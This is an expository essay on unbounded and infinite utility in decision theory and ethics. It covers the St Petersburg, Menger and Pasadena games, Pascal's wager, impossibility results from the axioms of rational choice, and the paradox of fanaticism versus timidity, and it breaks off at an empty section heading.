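# Unbounded and infinite utility in very large universes, and what it implies for risky AI development

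## Bounded, unbounded and infinite payoffs

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose under uncertainty. It works well if there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be, but mathematicians have known since the early eighteenth century, when the issue first came up over a coin-tossing game, that it runs into problems otherwise. The same problems now arise in arguments about very large universes, populations of simulated people and how much risk to take with advanced AI, because the possible payoffs have no obvious limit.

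### Expected utility

A prospect (also called a gamble or lottery) is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The rule is to pick the prospect with the highest expected utility.

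In a 1738 paper, published in English as Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket that pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price.

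Suppose the poor man's utility is the square root of the ducats he ends up with. Selling the ticket gives him a utility of √9,000, or about 95. Keeping it gives him an expected utility of ½ × √20,000 + ½ × 0, or about 71. He should sell, and he should take any offer above 5,000 ducats. The rich man follows the same rule with a different utility function. Because 20,000 ducats hardly change his life, each ducat matters about as much to him as the last, so he prefers the ticket's expected 10,000 ducats to a certain 9,000.

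Utility can measure things other than money or self-interest. A total utilitarian, who holds that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in it, can use that sum as the utility function. The sum has no natural upper limit, because there could always be more people.

### Where infinity comes in

People mean four different things by infinite or unlimited value, and these are easy to confuse.

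- Unbounded utility is a property of a utility function. Every outcome has a finite value, but whatever number one names, some outcome has a value above it. (It isn't enough that more is always better. The function 1 − 1/(1 + x) keeps rising as x grows and never gets past 1, so it is bounded.)
- An infinite payoff is a single outcome whose value is itself infinite. Eternal bliss is the traditional candidate.
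- A prospect with infinite expected value is a gamble whose probability-weighted sum has no finite total. Every outcome in it may be finite.
- A world that contains infinite value involves no gamble at all. If the universe goes on forever and has happy people throughout, its total welfare is infinite whatever anyone does.

Unbounded utility makes infinite expected value possible, but when every payoff is finite, only a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes can have it. Bounded utility rules it out, because an average cannot exceed the upper limit on the values being averaged. If a payoff can be infinite, a gamble with two outcomes can have infinite expected value. In a world of infinite value, even knowing exactly what each act will lead to does not help an agent choose, because every act leads to the same infinite total.

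### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, posed the original problem, which used a die, in a 1713 letter. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728 by replacing the die with a coin. In the usual modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips.

| First heads on flip | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
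|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 |
| n | 1/2^n | $2^n | $1 |

Each possible outcome adds one dollar to the expected value, and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the expected value is infinite. Anyone who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any price to play. Yet three plays in four pay $4 or less, and few people would pay more than $20 for a ticket, according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024).

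None of the prizes is infinite, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses, and the player is certain to win a finite sum. Oddly, the game is therefore worth more than every prize it can pay. However much the player has just won, even a billion dollars, she should be willing to give it all back to play again.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover argue for the game's infinite value without using an infinite sum, which suggests that the infinity is not just a trick of notation. A version of the game that stops and pays nothing if heads has not come up by the tenth flip is worth $10. The version that stops after eleven flips is worth $11, and so on. The full game is at least as good as each of these, so it is worth more than any finite amount.

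Now put a limit on the bank. Suppose it can pay at most 2^40 dollars, which is about $1.1 trillion. The first 40 outcomes still contribute a dollar each. All the later ones pay 2^40 dollars, and since the chance of getting past the fortieth flip is 1/2^40, together they contribute one more dollar:

40 × $1 + (1/2^40) × $2^40 = $41.

If the bank has only a trillion dollars, the game's expected value falls from infinity to about $41. A richer bank barely changes this, because each doubling of its funds adds only one dollar. A bank with 10^80 dollars, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, would raise the expected value to about $267. Nearly all of the infinite value came from payoffs too large for any bank to cover and too improbable for any player to live to see.

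Cramer did this calculation in 1728, with a cap of 2^24 ducats and prizes half the size, and got 13 ducats. In one sentence of the letter that Bernoulli reprints, he described the cap both as the sum above which more money is worth nothing extra to the player and as the most the player can win. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the first description is a claim about what the player cares about (bounded utility), while the second is about what the world can deliver (a finite bank).

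A finite bank resolves the paradox only if the player is completely sure that the bank's funds are limited. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought the limit was enough, because anyone who offers the game is lying about their funds. But suppose the player is 99.9999% confident that the bank stops at 2^40 dollars and leaves a one-in-a-million chance that it can pay any prize. Her expected value is 0.999999 × $41 plus 0.000001 × ∞, which is infinite again. Hájek and Michael Smithson call the paradox contagious for this reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If the one-in-a-million chance were instead that the bank had twice as much money, it would change her expected value by only a tiny fraction of a dollar.

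One could perhaps claim to be sure that payoffs in dollars are finite. Chen and Wang note that most people agree the financial world is finite, but they treat whether the world itself is finite as a separate, possibly philosophical question.

### Bernoulli's logarithm and Menger's reply

Bernoulli's own solution changed the utility of the money rather than the amount the bank could pay. He assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, so one ducat adds twice as much utility for someone with 500 ducats as for someone with 1,000. Adding up these small gains makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, whether from $2 to $4 or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

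This tames the game nicely. Each further flip doubles the prize, which now adds only one fixed step of utility, while the probability halves. For a player with no other money, and counting utility in doublings from one dollar, the sum is

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2,

and two doublings is $4. With prizes half that size, Bernoulli put the value of the game at exactly two ducats for a player who owns nothing, and at about three, four and six ducats for players with fortunes of 10, 100 and 1,000. These look like prices that real people might pay.

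The mathematician Karl Menger replied in 1934 that Bernoulli had solved only one version of the problem. If utility grows slowly with money, payoffs that grow faster can offset this. In Menger's game, a player who starts with wealth W has a 1/2^n probability of ending with W × e^(2^n). With logarithmic utility, that outcome is a gain of 2^n, so the expected gain is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Payoffs of 4^n dollars give the same sum for the square-root utility that Cramer had proposed as an alternative, because the square root of 4^n is 2^n.

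Every unbounded utility function allows a gamble with infinite expected utility. Because the function has no ceiling, for each positive integer n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2^n. If the gamble offers that prize with probability 1/2^n, each outcome contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. If the function has a ceiling B, no prize has a utility of 2^n once 2^n is greater than B, and no gamble can have an expected utility above B.

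Menger's prizes are absurdly large as sums of money, since heads on the tenth flip multiplies the player's fortune by more than 10^444. The modern literature therefore replaces money with prizes of 2^n units of utility, in whatever form the player values. The economist Robert Aumann suggested open-ended experiences, but days in heaven or the number of good lives in a population would also work.

Many economists, including Kenneth Arrow, accepted Menger's conclusion that utility must be bounded, and Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism." Peters (2011) disagrees in *Menger 1934 revisited*, pointing out that even the worst result in Menger's game pays more than six times the player's wealth. A player who stakes everything she owns still comes out ahead, so her willingness to play is not paradoxical. Peters also notes that with logarithmic utility,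 the loss from spending one's last dollar is infinite, so the game involves an infinite loss as well as an infinite expected gain.

The observation about the worst case is correct, but it depends on an easily changed detail of the game. If the game pays nothing unless the coin lands tails at least nine times in a row, and pays Menger's prizes after that, its expected utility is still infinite, because dropping the first nine outcomes removes only a finite amount from an infinite sum. A player with logarithmic utility should now give up all but her last cent for a ticket that leaves her with only that cent 511 times out of 512. I think this fully restores the original paradox.

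In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2010) replaces expected utility with a rule based on how fast a player's wealth would grow if she took the same kind of gamble repeatedly and kept reinvesting what she had. This is sensible for ordinary investing but has no clear application to a one-off choice, and Peters accepts that the method does not apply where equivalent gambles cannot follow one another.

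That leaves bounded utility as the direct solution, and Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, even interprets the various other solutions as disguised attempts to justify it. But if utility has an upper bound, an agent close to it hardly cares whether a vast good becomes twice as large, which is hard to accept if the good consists of people's lives. Unbounded utility also has a drawback, since it provably conflicts with basic axioms of rational choice.

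### Pascal's wager

So far every outcome has had finite value. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal used an infinitely valuable outcome to argue for religious belief. If God exists, the believer gains eternal bliss, which is infinitely good, while the costs of belief are finite. Any positive probability that God exists, however small, then gives belief an infinite expected value, which no finite cost can outweigh.

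If heaven has infinite utility, any chance of reaching it has infinite expected value, however small the chance. Heaven for certain has an expected value of 1 × ∞ = ∞, heaven on the flip of a coin has ½ × ∞ = ∞, and one ticket in a trillion-ticket lottery for heaven also has ∞. An agent who ranks prospects by expected utility has to be indifferent between all three. A person who turns down Pascal's wager still has some chance of coming to believe later, so turning it down has infinite expected value as well, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer belief to unbelief.

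*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) uses simple gambles to show how infinite payoffs undermine comparisons of expected value. Three coin flips all pay infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first pays nothing, the second pays 10,000 and the third loses 10,000. The second is clearly the best and the third the worst, but all three have the same infinite expected value. If tails instead brings an infinite loss, the expected value becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, even if the coin favours heads or tails by nine to one.

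Large finite payoffs behave differently from infinite ones. If heaven were worth 10^30 units, a coin flip for it would be worth half as much as certainty, and any increase in the probability would make the gamble better. An agent with unbounded utility may chase very small chances of very large goods, but she still prefers a larger chance of the same good to a smaller one. With an infinite payoff and ordinary arithmetic, she no longer has that preference, because every nonzero chance has the same infinite expected value. Chen and Rubio restore the preference by using surreal numbers, a larger number system in which half of an infinite quantity is less than the whole.

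### The Pasadena game

Problems of the ∞ − ∞ kind can arise even when every payoff is finite, as in the Pasadena game from Nover and Hájek (2004), *Vexing expectations*, which has no expected value.

The coin works as before. If the first heads comes on an odd-numbered flip n, the player wins 2^n/n units of utility. If n is even, she loses 2^n/n. So she wins 2 on the first flip, loses 2 on the second, wins 8/3 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth and wins 32/5 on the fifth. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

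1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order the sum settles down to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But take the same terms in another order, with two losses after every gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

Combining each gain with the loss right after it (1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6) gives the series 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half of the original. The game now seems to be worth about 0.35.

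Reordering the terms can also produce any other sum, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. To get 345.68, for example, we can add gains until the running total passes 345.68, then losses until it drops below, and keep alternating. Every term eventually gets used, and because the terms shrink towards zero, the total converges to 345.68. This is the Riemann rearrangement theorem, which also allows orders in which the sum goes to plus or minus infinity.

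Nover and Hájek reject the reply that one should add the terms in the order of the flips. They imagine that someone writes each payoff on a card (if heads first comes up on flip 1, you win 2, and so on), drops the cards, and picks them up in a different order. The game hasn't changed. The same payoffs can also be set up without flips. Throw a dart at a line, and let it pay the first prize if it lands in the first half, the second prize if it lands in the next quarter, and so on. These outcomes don't occur in a sequence, so there is no natural order in which to add the terms.

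The philosopher Mark Colyvan has argued that the question of whether to play is ill-posed. Hájek and Nover (2006), in *Perplexing expectations*, reject this, and the description of the game does seem complete. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every case, so it is plainly better, but expected values can't show this because neither game has one. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report a result by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games, including values that rank Pasadena highest.

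The Pasadena game requires a utility function that is unbounded in both directions. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, the expected losses have a finite total, so the expected value is either finite or plus infinity. If there is no limit in either direction, the problem spreads in the same way as the St Petersburg paradox. Even a one-in-a-million chance of having to play the Pasadena game leaves a prospect without an expected value, however ordinary the rest of it is.

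## Why unbounded utility conflicts with axioms of rational choice

The case for expected utility rests on axioms, which are simple rules about what patterns of preference are reasonable. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone who follows a short list of axioms ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. When utility is unbounded, the natural extensions of these axioms to infinitely many outcomes contradict each other, so an agent cannot satisfy them all, even by using another method to rank games that have no expected value.

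### Four axioms

- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice.
- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. If Ana prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, she should also prefer a coin flip between Rome and staying home to a coin flip between Oslo and staying home.
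- **The sure-thing principle.** If one option is better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is better before anyone knows the answer. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew they would lose. He should buy it now.
- **Dominance over countably many outcomes.** This applies the same idea to questions with infinitely many possible answers, such as how many flips a coin takes to land heads. Take a game with a prize for each number of flips, and swap every prize for something better. The new game should be better than the old one.

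The Altadena game beats the Pasadena game because it pays one unit more however the coin lands. The last axiom is stronger than the principle behind that comparison, because it also covers swaps that replace a prize with a gamble that is better as a whole but could turn out worse than the prize.

### A contradiction from swapping prizes

Let S be a prospect that gives 3^n units of utility with probability 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3, ... Suppose we replace each prize with a 50% chance of the next larger prize and a 50% chance of nothing.

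| Prize in S | Probability | Swap for an even chance of | Value of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 or 9 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 0 or 27 | 13.5 |
| 27 | 1/8 | 0 or 81 | 40.5 |
| 3^n | 1/2^n | 0 or 3^(n+1) | 1.5 × 3^n |

Each new prize is worth 50% more than the one it replaces, so the new prospect, T, is better than S by dominance over countably many outcomes.

But T has a 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 chance of giving 0. It has half of a 1/2 chance, or 1/4, of giving 9, half of a 1/4 chance, or 1/8, of giving 27, and so on. S gives 9, 27 and every larger prize with the same probabilities as T, so they differ only in that S has a 1/2 chance of giving 3 where T has a 1/2 chance of giving 0. By ordinary independence, S is better than T. S and T are then each better than the other, which is impossible.

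The proof uses expected values only for gambles between two outcomes, not for S or T, so it works whether the agent calls the value of S infinite, undefined or something else. It does assume that two prospects are equally good if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities.

Infinitely many improvements add up to a loss here because S has no top prize. Suppose instead that S stops after 40 flips and pays nothing if heads hasn't come up by then. The same swaps then lose a 1/2 chance of 3, worth 1.5, and gain a 1/2^41 chance of 3^41, worth about 17 million. They are a huge improvement overall, but all of it comes from the new top prize. In the full version of S, each new prize replaces an old one, so the only net change is the loss of the 1/2 chance of 3.

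If utility has a ceiling, the first step fails. With a ceiling of 1,000, an even chance of 0 or a better prize is worth at most 500, so no such swap improves on a prize of 729.

### Christiano's three results

This proof is a numerical case of the weak result in Paul Christiano's *Impossibility Results for Unbounded Utilities*, which defines unbounded utility in terms of preferences rather than numbers. The definition requires a baseline outcome and an endless sequence of better outcomes. For each outcome in the sequence, a 50% chance of the next outcome and a 50% chance of the baseline is better than getting the current outcome for certain. Such preferences conflict with transitivity and dominance over countably many lotteries.

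One could respond by giving up dominance for prospects like S and T and treating them as incomparable. Christiano's strong result makes this harder. It assumes utility is unbounded in both directions and replaces dominance with a weaker axiom that only compares a lottery with a single fixed outcome. Under this axiom, a lottery is better than an outcome if it is a mixture of parts that are all better than that outcome, and worse if the parts are all worse.

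For example, a lottery could pay 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. We can group the payoffs into pairs, starting with 1 and −3. The first payoff in each pair is twice as likely as the second, so this pair is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3. The next pair, 9 and −27, is worth −3. Every pair is worse than 0, so the lottery is worse than 0. But we can also leave the 1 on its own and start pairing at −3. The pair −3 and 9 is then worth 1, and the pair −27 and 81 is worth 9. Every part is now better than 0, so the same lottery is also better than 0.

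In the Pasadena game, the sum depends on the order of the terms. Here we don't need to add up the whole series, because every part supports the same conclusion.

The last version replaces dominance with an axiom about indifference. If every part of a mixture is as good as a given outcome, so is the whole mixture. Let the payoffs be 1, −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. Pairing the payoffs from the start gives parts that are each worth 0, so the lottery is worth 0. Pairing them from −2 onwards also gives parts worth 0, but leaves a 1/2 chance of 1 unpaired. A 1/2 chance of something good and a 1/2 chance of something neutral should be better than neutral, so the lottery is also worth more than 0. Besides the indifference axiom and that last assumption, the argument needs only that a part can be exchanged for something equally good.

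### What breaking the axiom costs

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how an agent can lose money by violating the countable version of the sure-thing principle. Lin values each extra dollar equally and has a ticket, A, for the St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 plus ticket B, for a separate game with its own coin, in exchange for A. The two tickets are equally good, and the round trip to make the trade costs only $50, so Lin goes. At the door she learns that B's game has already been played and that B pays $16. The trade would now give her $116 for A, which she values above any finite sum, so she keeps A and goes home $50 poorer.

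Lin would have kept A whatever B paid, not only at $16, because any payout would be finite. She could therefore have known in advance that the trip would cost her $50 and achieve nothing. If the games' bank were limited to a trillion dollars, A would be worth about $41 to her, and she would gladly trade it for $116.

Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose instead that the stranger will visit Lin, tell her what A pays, and then offer her B in exchange for A plus $100. Lin foresees that she will accept the offer no matter what A pays, which will leave her with B minus $100. She would rather pay the stranger $50 not to come, which means paying to avoid information, even though she could listen to him, refuse the trade, and keep A for free.

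Given any particular result for A, Lin prefers B, and given any particular result for B, she prefers A. The countable sure-thing principle therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other. Countable independence, which is the same principle stated for probabilities instead of events, gives a shorter proof. The St Petersburg game is a mixture of its prizes, and it is also a mixture, in the same proportions, of copies of itself. Since the game is better than any of its prizes, countable independence implies that the mixture of copies is better than the mixture of prizes. But both mixtures are the same game, so the game must be better than itself.

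Larger number systems don't help. The game is worth more to Lin than any finite sum. But it is certain to pay a finite amount, so it is worth less to her than anything she values above all finite sums. No outcome, then, could be worth exactly as much as the game. Russell and Isaacs point out that this means no theory that gives every prospect a utility can represent Lin's preferences, even if the utilities are surreal numbers like Chen and Rubio's.

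They also show that if preferences are transitive and complete (any two prospects are comparable), countable independence is equivalent to ordinary independence plus a condition called Limitedness. Limitedness rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline.

The axioms require something slightly weaker than bounded utility. Suppose Maggie considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than one to the park, so that she would give up any chance of the park for a tiny increase in her chance of the aquarium. Her preferences satisfy the axioms. There could even be something infinitely better than the aquarium, as long as the sequence of infinitely better outcomes ends somewhere. So the axioms allow an infinite payoff like Pascal's heaven but rule out an endless supply of ever larger finite payoffs.

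### The same conflict in ethics

Moral theories can run into the same contradiction without any version of independence. This time the conflict is between three other principles.

- **Stochastic dominance.** If X is at least as likely as Y to turn out at least as good as any given outcome, then X is at least as good as Y. If X is also strictly more likely to reach some level, X is better. A 2% chance of a prize beats a 1% chance of the same prize.
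- **Impartiality.** Replacing a person with someone else who has the same welfare doesn't change how good an outcome is.
- **Anteriority.** Two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in both, and the same chances of each level of welfare if they do exist. This is a weak form of the Pareto principle, applied to risky prospects.

Goodsell (2021) proves in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* that Anteriority conflicts with the other two. The proof assumes only transitivity, a wide enough range of prospects, and that adding two people at some level of welfare would make at least one population better or worse.

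Goodsell illustrates the problem with a story. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, on toss n, then presses a red or a blue button at random. Saturn's representative has set the blue button to create 2^n people on Saturn. Jupiter's representative must choose which button will create 2^n people on Jupiter. Suppose everyone created would be happy and happy lives add value.

If Jupiter picks red, exactly one planet gets new people. If Jupiter picks blue, there is a 1/2 chance that neither planet does and a 1/2 chance that both do. Each possible person on either planet is equally likely to exist under either choice, so Anteriority implies that the choices are equally good, even though they lead to different numbers of people.

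| People created | Probability if Jupiter picks red | Probability if Jupiter picks blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The rows continue to match from 4 upwards. Impartiality means it doesn't matter which planet the people live on, so red is equivalent to blue plus two extra people half the time. Red is therefore better by stochastic dominance. As with S and T, doubling the prize and halving its probability moves every prize up one place and leaves a gap at the bottom.

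For a total utilitarian, the conflict can arise with only two people. Goodsell considers two prospects for Ann and Bob that depend on a positive whole number n, which has probability 1/2^n. In the first, both get a welfare of 2^n. In the second, a fair coin decides which of them gets 2^(n+1), and the other gets 2. In both prospects, Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on, so Anteriority makes the prospects equally good. Yet whatever n is, their combined welfare is two units higher in the second prospect, at 2^(n+1) + 2 rather than 2^(n+1).

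Russell (2023), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, derives a similar contradiction from separability, the principle that parts of the world one can't affect should make no difference to which option is better. Separability and stochastic dominance are inconsistent if a large enough gain far away can always make up for a loss nearby, as impartiality implies. The planets example shows how this conflicts with separability. If Saturn's representative had done nothing, red and blue would be equally good choices for Jupiter. Because Saturn has set the blue button, red is better, even though Jupiter can't affect Saturn.

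These results are especially awkward for utilitarians, who often rely on principles like these. For example, the economist John Harsanyi's influential argument for utilitarianism assumes a stronger Pareto principle for risky prospects. Goodsell concludes that Anteriority is false in general. Restricting it to prospects in which only finitely many people might ever exist avoids the contradiction about the planets, but not the one about Ann and Bob.

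### Bounding utility or giving up probabilities

Bounding utility avoids Christiano's contradictions and Lin's losses, but it means being nearly indifferent to additional good beyond a certain point. Russell and Isaacs are reluctant to accept bounded utility, even though their own arguments favour it. They consider a Methuselah who would prefer any chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, if the number of extra years were large enough. This preference seems reasonable, but it makes his utility unbounded and exposes him to Lin's losses. They say they are unsure what to think.

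Bounding utility doesn't resolve the problem with the planets either, because Goodsell's proof doesn't assume that value is unbounded. Suppose each extra happy person adds less value than the last, so that the total never passes some limit. Two new people are still better than none, so stochastic dominance ranks red above blue, while Anteriority implies that they are equally good. Someone who bounds utility therefore still has to give up one of the three principles.

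Another option is to deny that the value of a prospect depends only on its probabilities and outcomes. *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2009) shows that an agent who sets coherent prices for gambles like the St Petersburg game must prefer some gambles to others that have the same probabilities and payoffs.

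The example of Ann and Bob helps explain this if we suppose that one person could own both their gambles. Together, the two gambles always pay two units more in the second prospect than in the first. If all four gambles had the same price, and prices added up, the two pairs would cost the same although the second is certain to pay more. So the prices have to differ, even though each gamble offers the same chances of the same prizes.

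This keeps prices consistent, but the owner now has to care which coin decides her prize, even when she knows both coins are fair. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, thinks this drawback probably outweighs the benefit.

Christiano goes further and suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility should perhaps stop ranking lotteries altogether. They would then have no preferences between probability distributions for the axioms to constrain. They would still have preferences between uncertain situations, but these would need some other kind of analysis. Christiano allows that this may be too drastic. It would be a strange way to save unbounded utility, since "twice as good" usually means that a 1/2 chance of the better thing is worth as much as the other thing for sure.

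### Restricting the axioms to finitely many outcomes

The remaining option is to keep the sure-thing principle for questions with finitely many answers and drop it for questions with infinitely many. Goodsell's *Decision Theory Unbound* (2024) makes the best case for this. Its theory, DTU, combines unbounded utility with transitivity, completeness, the ordinary sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance, and the paper proves that these are consistent. Accepting unbounded utility therefore doesn't require giving up the rest of orthodox decision theory.

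The core of the proof is a way to compare prospects that have no expected value. It sets a cap and counts any utility above the cap as equal to it, with a similar floor for very negative utilities. Every prospect then has a finite expected value. Prospect X is at least as good as prospect Y if X's capped expected value is at least as high as Y's for every sufficiently high cap. Some pairs of prospects keep switching order as the cap rises, and ranking those requires a further mathematical step.

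S and T are easy to rank this way. At any cap of 3 or more, S is ahead by exactly 1.5, because of its 1/2 chance of paying 3. T never benefits from its better prizes, because every cap cuts some of them off. At a cap of 27, for instance, an even chance of 0 or 81 counts as only 13.5, less than the 27 it replaced. T therefore ranks below S even though every swap was an improvement, and this ranking violates only the countable axiom.

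Goodsell shows that the countable sure-thing principle leads to a contradiction even if we apply completeness, and the assumption that only probabilities and outcomes matter, only to prospects with finitely many outcomes. This is also a reason to single out the principle, since restricting the other two assumptions in this way doesn't rescue it.

Extending the principle from finitely many outcomes to countably many requires a further assumption. The ordinary principle lets an agent separate one outcome from a prospect, count its contribution, and repeat this any finite number of times. It doesn't follow that she can count infinitely many contributions at once. In the Pasadena game, for example, their sum depends on the order in which they are added.

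The restriction weakens expected utility theory even for some prospects with finite expected utility. For example, a prospect that pays n with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of 2, but its capped value is always slightly less than 2 (about 1.998 with a cap of 10), so the capped comparison ranks it below a guaranteed 2. DTU is consistent with both this ranking and the usual one, on which the two are equally good. Adding an axiom can secure the usual ranking. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) uses a condition called truncation-continuity to extend the classical theorems to unbounded utility for any distribution with a finite mean. Goodsell doubts expected utility even for these distributions, because the natural argument for it relies on the countable principle.

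Russell and Isaacs object that the usual arguments for the finite principle support the countable one equally well. Someone who violates the finite principle can also end up paying for nothing, or paying to avoid information, and decision theorists usually take this as proof of irrationality. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also ordinary, since no finite list covers everything one might see on looking out of a window. Defending Lin on the grounds that each of her choices was reasonable when she made it, and that her earlier and later selves failed to coordinate, would excuse violations of the finite principle too.

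DTU's consistency proof shows that Lin's preferences contain no contradiction, but it doesn't answer this objection, because she still loses $50. The restriction is therefore hard to defend for anyone whose reason for accepting the finite principle is that violating it leads to sure losses. It is much easier to defend for someone who finds the finite principle obvious in itself and sees the countable one as a mistaken guess about infinity.

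DTU still ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. With unbounded utility, this means that for any sure good and any probability above zero, DTU ranks that probability of some sufficiently large payoff above the sure good.

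## Small chances of enormous payoffs

Fanaticism implies that we should give up a great and certain good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something better, if it is better by enough. Most people find this hard to believe. But *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either turn down trades that look excellent or have circular preferences.

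### The deathbed trades

A woman is on her deathbed, and God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years and works with probability 0.999. She accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and she accepts again. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Swaps made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
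|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

After 50,000 swaps she is almost certain to die that night, and she does. Yet each swap seemed worthwhile and multiplied her expected years of life by 9.99.

Diminishing returns don't solve the problem unless they impose a ceiling. If her utility is the logarithm of her years, she stops after 999 swaps, with a 37% chance of 10^999 years. But the devil can get her trading again by offering payoffs that grow faster, as in Menger's game. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion doesn't help either. It lets a cautious agent replace each probability p with a smaller weight, such as p². A one-in-a-million chance then gets a weight of one in a trillion, but the agent still takes the gamble if the payoff has more than a trillion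 times the utility of the safe option.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three features. The first is fanaticism, which they call recklessness. The second is timidity, which means that for any threshold, however small, there is some payoff whose probability can drop by less than that threshold and no increase in the payoff can make up for the drop. The third is non-transitivity, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

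There is no fourth option. Suppose a theory isn't timid. Then for every slight drop in probability, some larger payoff more than compensates. A finite series of these improvements leads from a certain payoff to a gamble with as small a probability of success as we like. If betterness is transitive, that gamble is better than the certain payoff, so the theory is fanatical.

### What each option costs

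Suppose the woman prefers each new ticket to the one before but also prefers the first ticket to the last. Then whichever of the 50,001 tickets she holds, she would rather have a different one. The devil could charge her a cent for each swap and another cent to go back to the first ticket, and then start again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set such non-transitive preferences aside, though they accept that the problems with the alternatives are a fair reason to take non-transitivity more seriously.

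Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives a case that makes the view it defends look as bad as possible. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria. Or she can fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might make it possible to run infinitely many blissful minds. Say her donation has a 1 in 10^100 chance of making that happen. Expected value theory still favours the research, and would even if the bednets saved a billion people. A large enough finite number of minds gives the same result.

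Fanatics also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. They would give up a certain century of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough finite life. A one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever is at least as good, so they must prefer that to the century too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants being confident, but not certain, that infinite payoffs are impossible. They have to divide their resources between a finite utopia and research into infinite payoffs. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, and keep going as it fails, until they are completely certain that it can't succeed.

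Today's fanatics might behave more normally, since a flourishing civilization seems most likely to discover any source of infinite value. But their reasons would be odd. They would avoid smoking mainly to live until someone discovers how to live forever, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly affect their decision.

People who are timid have to refuse some very good offers, even though timidity sounds more sensible. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of winning a prize that saves 1,000 lives. An improved prize saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each version almost always saves ten times as many people as the last, and its worst outcome saves only one fewer than the last version's worst outcome.

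By the thousandth version, the winning ticket saves 10^1,003 people, or nobody if there is a malfunction. A timid agent may well prefer the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 people to this 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003. If so, she has to believe that at least one of the thousand changes was not an improvement, even though each risked only one life.

### Ancient Egypt

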